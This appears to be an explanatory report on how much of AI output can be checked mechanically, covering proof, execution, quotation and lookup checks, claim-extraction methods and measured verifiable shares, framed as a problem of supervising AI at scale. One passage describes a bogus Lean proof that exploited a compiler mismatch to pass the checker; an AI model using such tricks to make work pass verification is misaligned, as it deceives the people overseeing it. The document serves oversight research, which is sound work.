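# How much of what AI systems say can be checked mechanically

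## What counts as a mechanical check on a claim?

A single reply from an AI system may state facts, quote a document, do a calculation, report on finished work, predict an outcome and recommend an action. A fixed procedure can settle some of these statements, while others need judgment. For example, a program can compare a quotation with its source, or run a piece of code and compare the result with the one promised. The share of statements that a fixed procedure can settle matters to anyone who supervises AI systems, because it limits how much of the checking a trusted procedure could take over. No single study appears to have measured this share for AI output as a whole, although researchers have measured parts of it in long answers, chat logs, research reports, code and mathematics.

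Supervisors struggle largely because of the volume of AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues also studied code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the rate of human review comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use. The method catches only traceable use, so some of the latter changes probably came from AI too. Earlier work on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, anticipated output that people could not understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of output could overwhelm human review long before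 that point.

Human effort already seems to limit what AI tools deliver. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, increased saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%, which is consistent with bottlenecks at the human steps in between. In the theoretical model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI labour grows with computing power, human oversight grows far more slowly, and the fraction of work that people can verify shrinks towards zero. A check that runs on a computer isn't held back by the supply of human oversight, provided that it can settle the claims at issue.

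*GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026. In September, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a human verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A program could do part of that work by checking whether a cited case exists and whether the quoted words appear in it. Those checks don't establish whether the case supports the lawyer's argument.

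### What makes a check mechanical

A claim here is a single statement in an AI output that a reader could accept or reject on its own. A mechanical check is a fixed procedure that returns a verdict on a claim without relying on human or model judgement.

"Mechanical" has an established meaning in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a mechanical method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, if carried out without error, produces the desired result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow it with pencil and paper, without insight, intuition or ingenuity. The standard example is the truth table, which tests whether a formula of elementary logic is true in every case.

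Designing a mechanical check may still require judgement. A person has to choose the tests for a program or the database for a lookup, and may choose badly. The definition covers only what happens once the procedure starts. A claim that fails its check is as checkable as one that passes.

### The four kinds of check

In a proof check, a program confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Its Claude model wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and Lean checked them. Nobody had to follow the argument for the result to count, but people still have to trust Lean's kernel (the program that accepts or rejects proofs), the axioms on which the proof rests,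 and the match between the formal statement and the theorem they have in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate comparison tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

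The list of trusted parts can grow without a casual user noticing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a bogus proof of a few lines that received Lean's usual blue check marks. The proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. That contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on an extra axiom that adds the compiler to the trusted parts. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms reveals it. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends checking them with a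 stricter tool that builds the proof in an isolated environment and can run several independently written kernels.

An execution check runs code, a test or a calculation and compares the result with the claim. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a typical check, which runs each program that a model writes against the test cases supplied with the problem and counts it as correct if it passes them all. Passing shows that the program works only to the extent that the tests cover what it is supposed to do. The rule for comparing results must also be reliable. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a script for marking mathematics that rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the model had put a box around it. A more tolerant program accepted the same answer.

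A quotation check matches quoted words against the text of the named source. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models argue for and against a claim using quoted evidence, and code compares each quotation with the passage it cites. The outcome can depend heavily on the matching rule. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of AI answers against professional codes of ethics, a model had to cite a fragment of the answer for each of 1,343 violations it reported. A search for the exact words found 62% of the fragments. Ignoring formatting symbols and counting partial matches raised the figure to 94%, and the other 85 fragments did not occur in the answers at all. Both rules are fixed, but neither checks meaning, so a quotation can match exactly and still misrepresent its source.

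A lookup check compares a claim with an entry in a database, document or other record. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) checked its own bibliography this way, using a tool that matched all 24 references against records in two databases of research papers and reported no errors. This shows that the cited works exist and that their details are right but, as the paper notes, not that every source supports the claim it is cited for. Anyone who relies on a lookup check trusts that the record is correct and current and that the tool found the right entry.

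### In principle, with the records at hand, and in fact

People who call a claim "checkable" may mean any of three things, and the differences are large enough to change a percentage.

In the weakest sense, a claim can be checked mechanically if some procedure would settle it in principle, given the right record and enough time. That procedure may be impractical. Truth tables, for example, become unworkable for formulas with more than a few variables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical method can tell, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether a proof of it exists. A proof checker may therefore be unable to check a mathematical claim given without its proof.

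A stricter definition requires that whoever runs the check has the information it needs. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the RTX 3060, a graphics card, has a memory bandwidth of 360 Gbps. A lookup can settle this only if the manufacturer's specifications are in a database, though the claim is equally objective either way.

In the strictest sense, a claim has been checked only if the check ran and returned a verdict rather than an inconclusive result. Even a verifiable claim can fail this test. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) extracted only verifiable claims from AI answers, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. They left out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Three people then compared 320 of these claims with Google search results and found 55% supported, about 3%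 contradicted and the remaining 42% inconclusive. Some claims were too vague, such as one about "a systematic review" of nicotine research that did not identify the review. For others, the search results did not confirm the link between the parts of the claim. The answers came from 2024 models and people made the judgments, so these figures do not measure the share of claims that can be checked mechanically.

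### Automated is not the same as mechanical

Many fact-checking systems replace those human readers with a model judge, a language model that decides whether evidence supports a claim. In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' system, a model splits an answer into statements, writes search queries, refines them over up to five rounds and then labels each statement as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The process involves no people at any stage, but it is not strictly mechanical, because a model has to interpret the claim and the evidence to reach a verdict.

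A language model's verdict on whether evidence supports a claim is not a mechanical check under the logicians' definition, even though the model is a program that follows exact instructions. With its settings frozen, a model can be very consistent. The model judge in *TenetBench* gave identical verdicts in three runs on the same 300 records. But the definition also requires that the instructions produce the desired result. A program that searches a text for a string of words meets this requirement, because whether the string appears is exactly what the user asked. The model's instructions guarantee that it will produce a verdict, but not that the verdict will be correct.

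Pavlíček and colleagues gave a small open model 300 real claims, each with a packet of evidence, and had it judge every claim five times. They turned random sampling off and changed only the order of the passages. The model gave the same verdict all five times on 200 of the claims. Larger models may well be steadier, but the order of the passages has no bearing on whether a claim is true, and a mechanical check on the same evidence could not have changed its verdict because the passages were reordered.

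Usage in the field is looser. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* lists exact matching, a program for comparing mathematical expressions, code execution and a model judge as "verifiers". *SearchArt* (2026) applies fixed rules first, then uses a model judge when the rules return "inconclusive", as they do with paraphrases or with two names for the same thing. This design is reasonable because strict rules reject correct answers that look different. The model judge tested in *Hybrid Reinforcement* made the opposite error and gave credit for partly correct answers. Under the loose sense, almost any factual statement would count towards the checkable share, because a model can always return a verdict on it. From here on, this report uses the strict sense, so only the first stage of a system like SearchArt's counts.

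### Computing the share

The basic formula is simple:

checkable share = units that a mechanical check could settle ÷ all units

The remainder is everything that no mechanical check can settle when the output appears. The sizes of the checkable part and the remainder depend on the unit counted, which may be a sentence, a claim, a conversation or a whole task.

In an invented example, a user uploads an electricity contract and last year's meter records and asks an assistant whether to change supplier. The assistant's answer contains eight claims.

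| | Claim | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract says "28 cents per kWh, fixed until 31 March" | Quotation, against the contract |
| 2 | The rival supplier charges 25 cents per kWh | Lookup, in its published price list |
| 3 | The household used 3,000 kWh last year | Lookup, in the meter records |
| 4 | At these rates and that level of use, switching saves $90 a year | Execution: 3,000 × (0.28 − 0.25) = 90 |
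| 5 | Most people who switch supplier are glad they did | None: surveys could bear on it, but someone must judge whether they fit |
| 6 | The exit fee is relatively cheap | None: it depends on what counts as cheap |
| 7 | Market prices will fall in the spring | None yet: a lookup becomes possible later |
| 8 | The household should switch now | None |

Four of the eight claims (50%) can be checked mechanically. An ordinary answer like this one contains nothing that can be verified with a proof check.

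Small changes in circumstances can alter the share of claims that are checkable. If the user had not uploaded the meter records, claim 3 would be checkable only in principle, and the share checkable with the records at hand would drop to three in eight, or 37.5%. Claim 4 would still be checkable because its arithmetic holds for whatever consumption the answer assumes, but the saving would then depend on an unchecked number. If the rival's price list contained two tariffs with nearly the same name, the lookup for claim 2 might be inconclusive, leaving two claims in eight actually settled. A model judge with access to surveys could judge claim 5, which in the loose sense would raise the original 50% to 62.5%.

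Claim 6 resembles another example from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, the statement that the difference in bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Both numbers are easy to look up, but no record contains a standard for "small". The assistant could have written that the exit fee is lower than the first year's saving, which a calculation would settle, but that is a different claim and perhaps not the one the user cares about.

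The choice of unit matters even more. Suppose the answer has four sentences: the first joins claims 1 and 6, the second contains claims 2 to 4, the third is claim 5, and the last combines the forecast with the recommendation. If a sentence counts only when every claim in it has a check, the share is 25%. If one checkable claim is enough, the share is 50% again. If the unit is the whole conversation, the first rule gives 0% and the second gives 100%. If the unit is the task, the share is also 0%, because the user wanted to know whether to switch and no procedure can settle claim 8. A request to repair a faulty program could count as fully checkable, because a good set of tests might settle the whole task even if the assistant made many uncheckable remarks about the code.

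## How is an answer broken into separate claims?

The answer about electricity suppliers came with its eight claims already separated. Real answers are continuous text, and a single sentence may combine a date, an opinion and a guess. Working out what share of the claims is checkable therefore requires first splitting the answer into a list of claims, a step researchers call decomposition. Most methods also rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer, which is called decontextualization.

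All the main methods use a language model to list the claims in an answer, so the list depends on the model's judgement even if every later check is mechanical. The methods differ most in how they treat content that no evidence could settle. This matters because anything a method leaves out is also missing from the total used to calculate any share of the claims.

### Splitting everything

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that much later work adapts. It measures the accuracy of biographies written by language models by breaking them into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

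FActScore first splits a biography into sentences. A language model then receives each sentence on its own, along with eight worked examples, and lists the atomic facts in it. One of the examples divides a sentence about a "successful producer and engineer" and the musicians he worked with into ten facts, including "He is successful" and "Willie Nelson is an artist". For the original study, people corrected the model's lists. They split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model tended to divide sentences more finely than people did.

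FActScore doesn't filter out opinions or other unverifiable statements. In the original study, a second group of people compared each fact with Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They were told to mark unverifiable facts as "not supported", the same label used for false ones, although they could accept a subjective statement if Wikipedia made it look reasonable. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, and classed five as subjective. They had chosen biographies partly because subjective statements are rare in them, so the problem is probably larger in other kinds of writing.

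The method also leaves pronouns as they are. A claim like "He is a producer" causes little trouble if the checker already knows whose Wikipedia page to open, as in the original study, but it is useless as a web search because it doesn't name the person.

Wei and colleagues designed SAFE (2024) to work with web search. According to Song and colleagues, who developed a competing method, SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt with a short task description in front, then adds two steps. First, a model replaces vague references in each claim. Then a model decides whether the claim is relevant enough to the question to check.

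Filtering claims by relevance is a poor way to find the ones that can be checked, because the filter can keep relevant opinions and remove checkable facts that are off topic. Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts and found that its relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant, including one that gave the construction dates of an Italian castle in reply to a question asking for examples of especially beautiful castles. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or weren't claims at all. The sample is small, and the researchers who judged it were promoting a rival method.

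### Keeping only what evidence could settle

Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore (2024), leaves out unverifiable content when it extracts claims. Its prompt excludes opinions, advice, fiction, instructions, hypotheticals and personal experiences. Each claim describes a single event or state. An event is a change, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.", while a state is a lasting condition, such as a town's being in a particular county. Each claim also keeps every modifier that helps identify the things it mentions, such as a time, a place or a relative clause.

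VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in a single step, one sentence at a time. A model receives each sentence, marked, along with up to three sentences before it and one after it. If the text answers a question, the question comes first. The model takes claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to replace pronouns and phrases such as "the victims" with names. If it finds nothing verifiable, it returns "No verifiable claim."

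In one worked example in the prompt, the marked sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back", then speculates that the sport's history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The correct output leaves out the speculation and contains one claim, that Kevin Garnett said those words. A quotation check could settle that claim if the interview were available.

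Song and colleagues call this a working definition and concede it can be hard to apply. Their example is the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. The statement could describe a single state, or an event and two states. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation.

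VERIFY, a system from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2024), uses a model to split an answer into units and label each one as a fact, a claim, an instruction, a question, a "meta statement" such as a disclaimer, a piece of formatted data, or something else. It keeps only the facts and claims, and a second step rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own.

VERIFY uses "claim" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a statement that expresses a position or viewpoint. In a worked example about a Chinese pharmaceutical company, the founding year is a fact, while the statements that the company is "reputable" and committed to customer service are claims. VERIFY therefore keeps many opinions, and a later step labels them "undecidable" if the evidence doesn't settle them.

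Neither filter picks out the claims that a mechanical check could settle, because both methods were designed around evidence from web search. VERIFY discards code, equations and tables as formatted data, although a calculation could show whether an equation holds. VeriScore's prompt excludes lists of references, although a lookup could show whether the cited works exist. But VeriScore kept the statement that "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape", which no fixed procedure could settle. A count of verifiable claims can therefore be higher or lower than a count of mechanically checkable ones.

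### Dropping what is unclear

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify, which has a separate option, missing from VeriScore's prompt, for a pronoun that the context doesn't explain. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each sentence through three stages that each use a language model.

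1. **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It drops the sentence, keeps it whole, or rewrites it without the unverifiable part. For example, a sentence about a neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second loses the "mind blowing" and keeps the number.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. If the question and context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
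3. **Decomposition.** The model divides what is left into claims that stand alone, usually with square brackets around any context it has inferred.

The second stage can discard claims that could be checked. Claimify dropped a sentence citing CNN for a forecast that solar might become the main source of US electricity "as early as 10 years from now", partly because neither the question nor the context gave the current year. Someone with the CNN article could still have checked the attribution. Such losses are limited, since the stage removed between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model. The stage can also fail to notice missing information. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" may pass because it contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

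An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. A user asks about a bridge, and an assistant replies: "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931 and is beautiful. Clara Lund replaced Anna Reyes as its chief engineer in 1929. She later moved to Canada." The table shows the claims that result from applying the published rules of FActScore and Claimify by hand, so a model running either method might word them differently.

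| Sentence | FActScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931. | The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931. |
| | The Harwick Bridge is beautiful. | (removed as opinion) |
| Second | Clara Lund replaced Anna Reyes as its chief engineer. | Clara Lund replaced Anna Reyes as chief engineer [of the Harwick Bridge] in 1929. |
| | Clara Lund replaced Anna Reyes as its chief engineer in 1929. | |
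| Third | She later moved to Canada. | (sentence dropped, because "she" could be either engineer) |

Suppose that the bridge's official records give its opening date and the names and dates of its chief engineers. A lookup could then check three of FActScore's five claims, or 60%, and both of Claimify's, or 100%. Claimify's figure is higher for the same answer and records because it excludes the opinion and the unclear sentence. A share based on filtered claims describes only the text that passed the filter, so a share of the whole answer has to count the discarded material too.

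The two omitted claims also differ in whether they could be checked. No record could settle whether the bridge is beautiful, but the move to Canada might have been easy to look up if the assistant had written a name instead of "she".

### Testing the extracted claims

If a model misreports an answer while listing its claims, even a perfect check will judge something that isn't in the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore tested whether the source text entailed each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is true. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to extract claims with four methods from 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot had written using web search. GPT-4o then judged each claim against its source sentence, along with the surrounding context and the question.

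| Method | Claims entailed by the source |
|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% |

The difference between VeriScore and Claimify is not statistically significant. DnD, a 2024 method by Wanner and colleagues that splits and rewrites claims in a single prompt, did clearly worse, and about one in nine of its claims failed the test. The smaller gaps are less certain, because Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 of the claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on five, or about 6%, which is more than the difference between SAFE and the two best methods.

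Entailment scores don't measure omissions, because a method that extracted one entailed claim from a long answer would score 100%. To test for omissions, three annotators marked which of the 6,490 sentences in the answers contained a factual claim. VeriScore extracted at least one claim from only 68% of the sentences that contained one, compared with 94% for Claimify and more than 99% for SAFE and DnD. But SAFE correctly extracted nothing from only 6.5% of the sentences without a factual claim, and DnD from only 2.7%, compared with 88% for Claimify and 98% for VeriScore.

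Claimify has the best balance on these figures, though the standard may favour it, because one of its two authors was among the three annotators and had the final say on disagreements in the main round. Metropolitansky and Larson also compared versions of Claimify, which should be less affected by this problem. They scored how well each version captured verifiable details and left out unverifiable ones. The score fell from 83.7 to 54.4 out of 100 without the selection stage, and to 75.9 without disambiguation, which suggests that selection accounts for much of Claimify's performance.

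Song and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare VeriScore with SAFE. They took 15 texts from each of eight collections, which included Wikipedia articles, web pages, Reddit anecdotes, short stories, chatbot conversations and biographies. Three paid raters each read all 120 texts with the two methods' lists of claims, shown in random order, and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. GPT-4 had extracted the claims for half of the texts and Claude 3 Opus for the other half. The raters preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements (7%), and found the choice difficult in 19 of those 26. All three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 texts.

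Raters preferred VeriScore by a margin wide enough to show that they found SAFE's lists cluttered. They complained of trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and of four overlapping claims about one Napoleonic museum. However, the question they were asked favoured VeriScore, which was built to exclude unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save time and money. Raters could also have preferred VeriScore despite the many omissions found in the later test, because clutter is easier to notice than a missing claim.

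When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked the units extracted for VERIFY, two people judged each of 4,467 units from 160 answers, and both considered 82.6% of them verifiable and self-contained. The failures included offers of help, such as "I can provide you with some examples", and statements such as "She won the best actress award", which names neither the person nor the award. Agreement between the judges was only moderate, so people differ somewhat on what counts as a usable claim.

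### Copying instead of rewriting

Another risk of rewriting a claim is that the model may correct a mistake in it. If an answer gives the wrong year for a famous battle, a model that knows the right year might put it in the extracted claim, and the check would then miss the error. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) try to prevent this by instructing the model to copy claims word for word. Their system, HallDetect, uses small open models that run on a consumer graphics card and needs only one extraction call per answer.

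Copying also helps mechanical checking because, if a claim is an unbroken stretch of the answer, a text search can confirm that the answer contains it without a model judging entailment. Copied claims may still contain unclear pronouns, but this probably matters less for HallDetect than for a system that searches the web, because HallDetect compares each claim with a document supplied in advance. That comparison isn't mechanical, because it uses a small language model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't score the system's verdicts on single claims because the test data has labels only for whole answers.

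Other recent work treats the size of the unit as a choice. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, look for likely errors without using outside sources. They put the same question to a model several times and measure how consistently the replies support each part of the original answer. Scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, and the smaller unit helps to locate errors. But their method needs a language model to extract the claims before any checking begins, whereas simple rules can split a text into sentences.

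## How much of a long answer consists of verifiable claims?

In two studies of long answers, people labeled the sentences by hand instead of relying on a model's list of claims. They labeled 63% of the sentences as factual in one study and 85% in the other. In studies that counted claims instead, the verifiable share ranged from almost none in short stories to about 90% in some financial memos. Some verifiable claims cannot be checked mechanically, so the mechanically checkable share of ordinary prose is probably lower than these figures.

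### Sentences labelled by people

The lower figure comes from the human labels that Metropolitansky and Larson used to test Claimify and competing methods. Of the 6,490 sentences in the Copilot answers, 63% contained a factual claim. The answers cover a wide range of topics. Many include bulleted lists, and each list item counted as a sentence.

The annotators counted a sentence as verifiable if it contained at least one statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and that was specific enough for a fact-checker to know what to look for. They didn't consider whether the statement was true or relevant to the question, or whether evidence for it existed. A sentence praising the leadership of a company's chief executive counted, for example, because it also said who held the job. Advice, speculation and interpretation didn't count, and neither did most sentences that only introduced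 a list or summed up a paragraph. The 63% is therefore the share of sentences with some verifiable content, which may differ a good deal from the share of the content that is verifiable.

People needed practice to apply these rules consistently. Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the main round, when two people labelled each answer. Both labellers were confident about 82% of the sentences in the main round, and alpha for those sentences was 0.86.

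If each of the two annotators marked roughly 63% of sentences as factual, an alpha of 0.72 implies that they disagreed on about 13% of sentences. The factual share would then be about 56% counting only sentences that both marked, and about 70% counting those that at least one marked. Metropolitansky and Larson don't report this range, which is calculated from the published figures.

The higher result comes from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*. They used 500 Chinese answers to questions from a web-search dataset, which they describe as written by language models. Annotators gave each of the 2,907 sentences one of four labels:

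- fact: 2,484 sentences (85%)
- opinion: 258 (9%)
- instruction: 64 (2%)
- other, such as rhetorical questions and linking sentences: 101 (3%)

Part of the gap between 63% and 85% probably comes from the definitions. Zhang and colleagues define a fact as a description of an objectively existing entity or event, and don't require enough detail for a fact-checker to know where to start. Claimify rejected a sentence saying that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of history, because it named none of them. That sentence could well count as a fact under the looser definition. The Copilot answers are also longer, averaging about 16 sentences compared with about 6 for the Chinese ones, so they have more room for introductions, suggestions and closing remarks.

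### Claims per sentence in different genres

Song and colleagues compared genres while developing VeriScore. They had GPT-4 respond to 200 prompts from each of several collections, then used it to extract the verifiable claims, and divided the number of claims by the number of sentences.

| What GPT-4 wrote | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Replies to prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
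| Answers to factual questions, some with fast-changing answers | 1.00 |
| Explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Answers about specific objects and concepts | 2.24 |
| Continuations of passages from non-fiction books | 2.31 |

These ratios divide the number of verifiable claims by the number of sentences. A sentence can contain several claims, so a ratio can exceed 1, and it doesn't show what percentage of sentences contain a verifiable claim. A ten-sentence answer has a ratio of 1 if each sentence contains one verifiable claim. It also has a ratio of 1 if two sentences contain five each and the other eight contain none, although only 20% of its sentences then contain a verifiable claim.

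In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, VeriScore extracted 7,475 claims from the 6,490 Copilot sentences, or 1.15 per sentence, but all of them came from 40% of the sentences, which averaged 2.85 claims each. If the sentences with claims in the ShareGPT replies had the same average, the ratio of 0.92 claims per sentence would mean that VeriScore found claims in about a third of the sentences. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different answers and different versions of GPT-4. VeriScore also tends to miss factual sentences, so the true share in the ShareGPT replies could be higher.

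The ratios are more useful for comparing genres, because the same model wrote and processed all the texts. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical story contained about one verifiable claim, partly because VeriScore ignores fiction. The difference between 0.92 for ShareGPT and about 2 for biographies and history is more informative, because ShareGPT prompts come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, whereas researchers often choose biographies for being full of facts.

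### Investment memos from 2026 models

These studies all used models from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no comparable count for general answers from 2026 models. The closest measurement comes from finance. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies, covering 12 quarters, using only official documents such as quarterly filings and earnings releases. An automated pipeline then extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and compared them with the same documents.

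The pipeline labelled a claim "not applicable" if it fell outside direct factual verification. The share of such claims depended on the system:

| System | Claims outside factual verification | Claims per memo | Remaining claims per memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 63.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen, with qwen3.8-flash | 10.6% | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7% | 48.4 | 43.7 |
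| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 49.8 | 45.6 |

Between 81% and 92% of each system's claims could be factually verified, or 88% for the four systems together. The last column is calculated from the published counts. Codex had the lowest verifiable share even though its memos contained the most verifiable claims, because they also contained more claims of other kinds. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that an answer contains few verifiable claims.

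One would expect these memos to have a high share of verifiable claims, because the instructions required a table of key figures, banned ratings and price targets, and allowed causal statements only if the sources supported them. The pipeline also extracted only "material" statements, so the total excludes minor remarks. Even so, the pipeline couldn't resolve 5% to 11% of the claims from the documents, although it classed them as factually checkable.

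The labels contain some errors and have been only partly audited. Human reviewers found that the pipeline had assigned the correct type to 91% of 500 extracted claims. They also agreed with the pipeline on 188 of 200 claims it had marked as contradicted by the documents. But the paper still has placeholders for the audit results on "verified" claims, and its audit section reports no test of the "not applicable" label.

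The main results, side by side, are:

| Study | Text | Model period | Unit | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Copilot answers based on web search | 2024 or earlier | Sentence | People | 63% contain a factual claim |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese answers based on web search | 2024 or earlier | Sentence | People | 85% are facts |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4 responses in eight genres | 2024 | Claims per sentence | GPT-4 | 0.03 to 2.31 |
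| Luo and colleagues | Investment memos | 2026 | Claim | Automated pipeline | 81% to 92% are open to factual verification |

### What the writer was asked to do

Much of the variation in the figures comes from differences in genre, and the choice of questions probably makes most of the figures higher. Apart from the story prompts, Song and colleagues deliberately gathered prompts that seek facts. Luo and colleagues asked for reports on company results. People also ask chatbots to draft emails, suggest names and give advice, and the replies are likely to contain fewer verifiable claims.

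Even for the same task, the prompt can change the mix of claims in an answer. *AnalysisBank* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of claims in AI-written financial reports that offered analysis instead of restating the data. When GPT-5.1 received a plain request for a daily market report, 55% of its claims were analysis. The share was 29% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and 65% when the model also received patterns of analysis taken from expert reports. For reports on companies' earnings calls, the share was 46% with the plain request.

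Some analysis can be verified, so subtracting these percentages from 100 doesn't give the share of verifiable claims. For example, Yang and colleagues count splitting a fall in revenue into changes in volume and price as analysis, and a calculation could check that split. They also count the inference that a company gained market share because a rival's revenue fell more steeply. Market-share data could help check that claim, but the revenue figures alone wouldn't settle it. A report with more analysis probably contains more claims of the second kind, though they didn't measure this.

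### What counts as verifiable

Some benchmarks define verifiability by the presence of a source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test of research reports written by AI, classes a claim as verifiable if it has a citation or depends on another passage in the report that has one. Some claims are therefore "non-verifiable" even though evidence could settle them. One example is the claim that solar panels can last 50 years without degradation, if the report gives no source for it. Another is the statement that photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy, which needs no citation because it is common knowledge.

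Under this definition, removing every citation from a report would reduce its verifiable share to zero, even if its claims stayed the same. The share also depends on how hard the evaluator looks for sources. In the reports that Han and colleagues analysed, 62.5% of the verifiable claims had their own citation. An evaluator who counted only those would miss the other 37.5%, which relied on a citation elsewhere in the text.

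Separating verifiable from non-verifiable claims isn't easy to automate either. Han and colleagues compared labels from GPT-5-mini, the model they chose for this task, with experts' labels for 728 claims from two reports. The model scored 79 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed claims and false alarms.

Researchers also disagree about whether advice is verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to treat it as unverifiable. But an annotation note in *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking research reports, labels a recommendation about narrowing a research question "supported" by best practice, provided that the dataset treats recommendations as verifiable. For an answer that is mostly advice, the choice of rule could move the verifiable share from near zero to near 100%.

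*DeepFact* also gives a practical reason why full counts of the claims in research reports are rare. Such reports often contain hundreds or thousands of claims, too many for people to label. Its annotators therefore label a sample that favours claims central to the report and claims that an automatic checker rates as doubtful, so the share of verifiable claims in the sample wouldn't represent the whole report.

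### The effect of the extractor

The extraction method makes a large difference on real answers too. Besides VeriScore, Claimify, SAFE and DnD, Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run two methods that only classify sentences. AFaCTA combines several prompts to decide whether a sentence contains objective information, and Factcheck-GPT separates factual claims from opinions and other material.

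The paper gives each method's recall, the fraction of factual sentences that it flagged, and its precision, the fraction of flagged sentences that were factual. Together with the human figure of 63%, these determine how many sentences the method flagged:

share flagged = true share × recall ÷ precision

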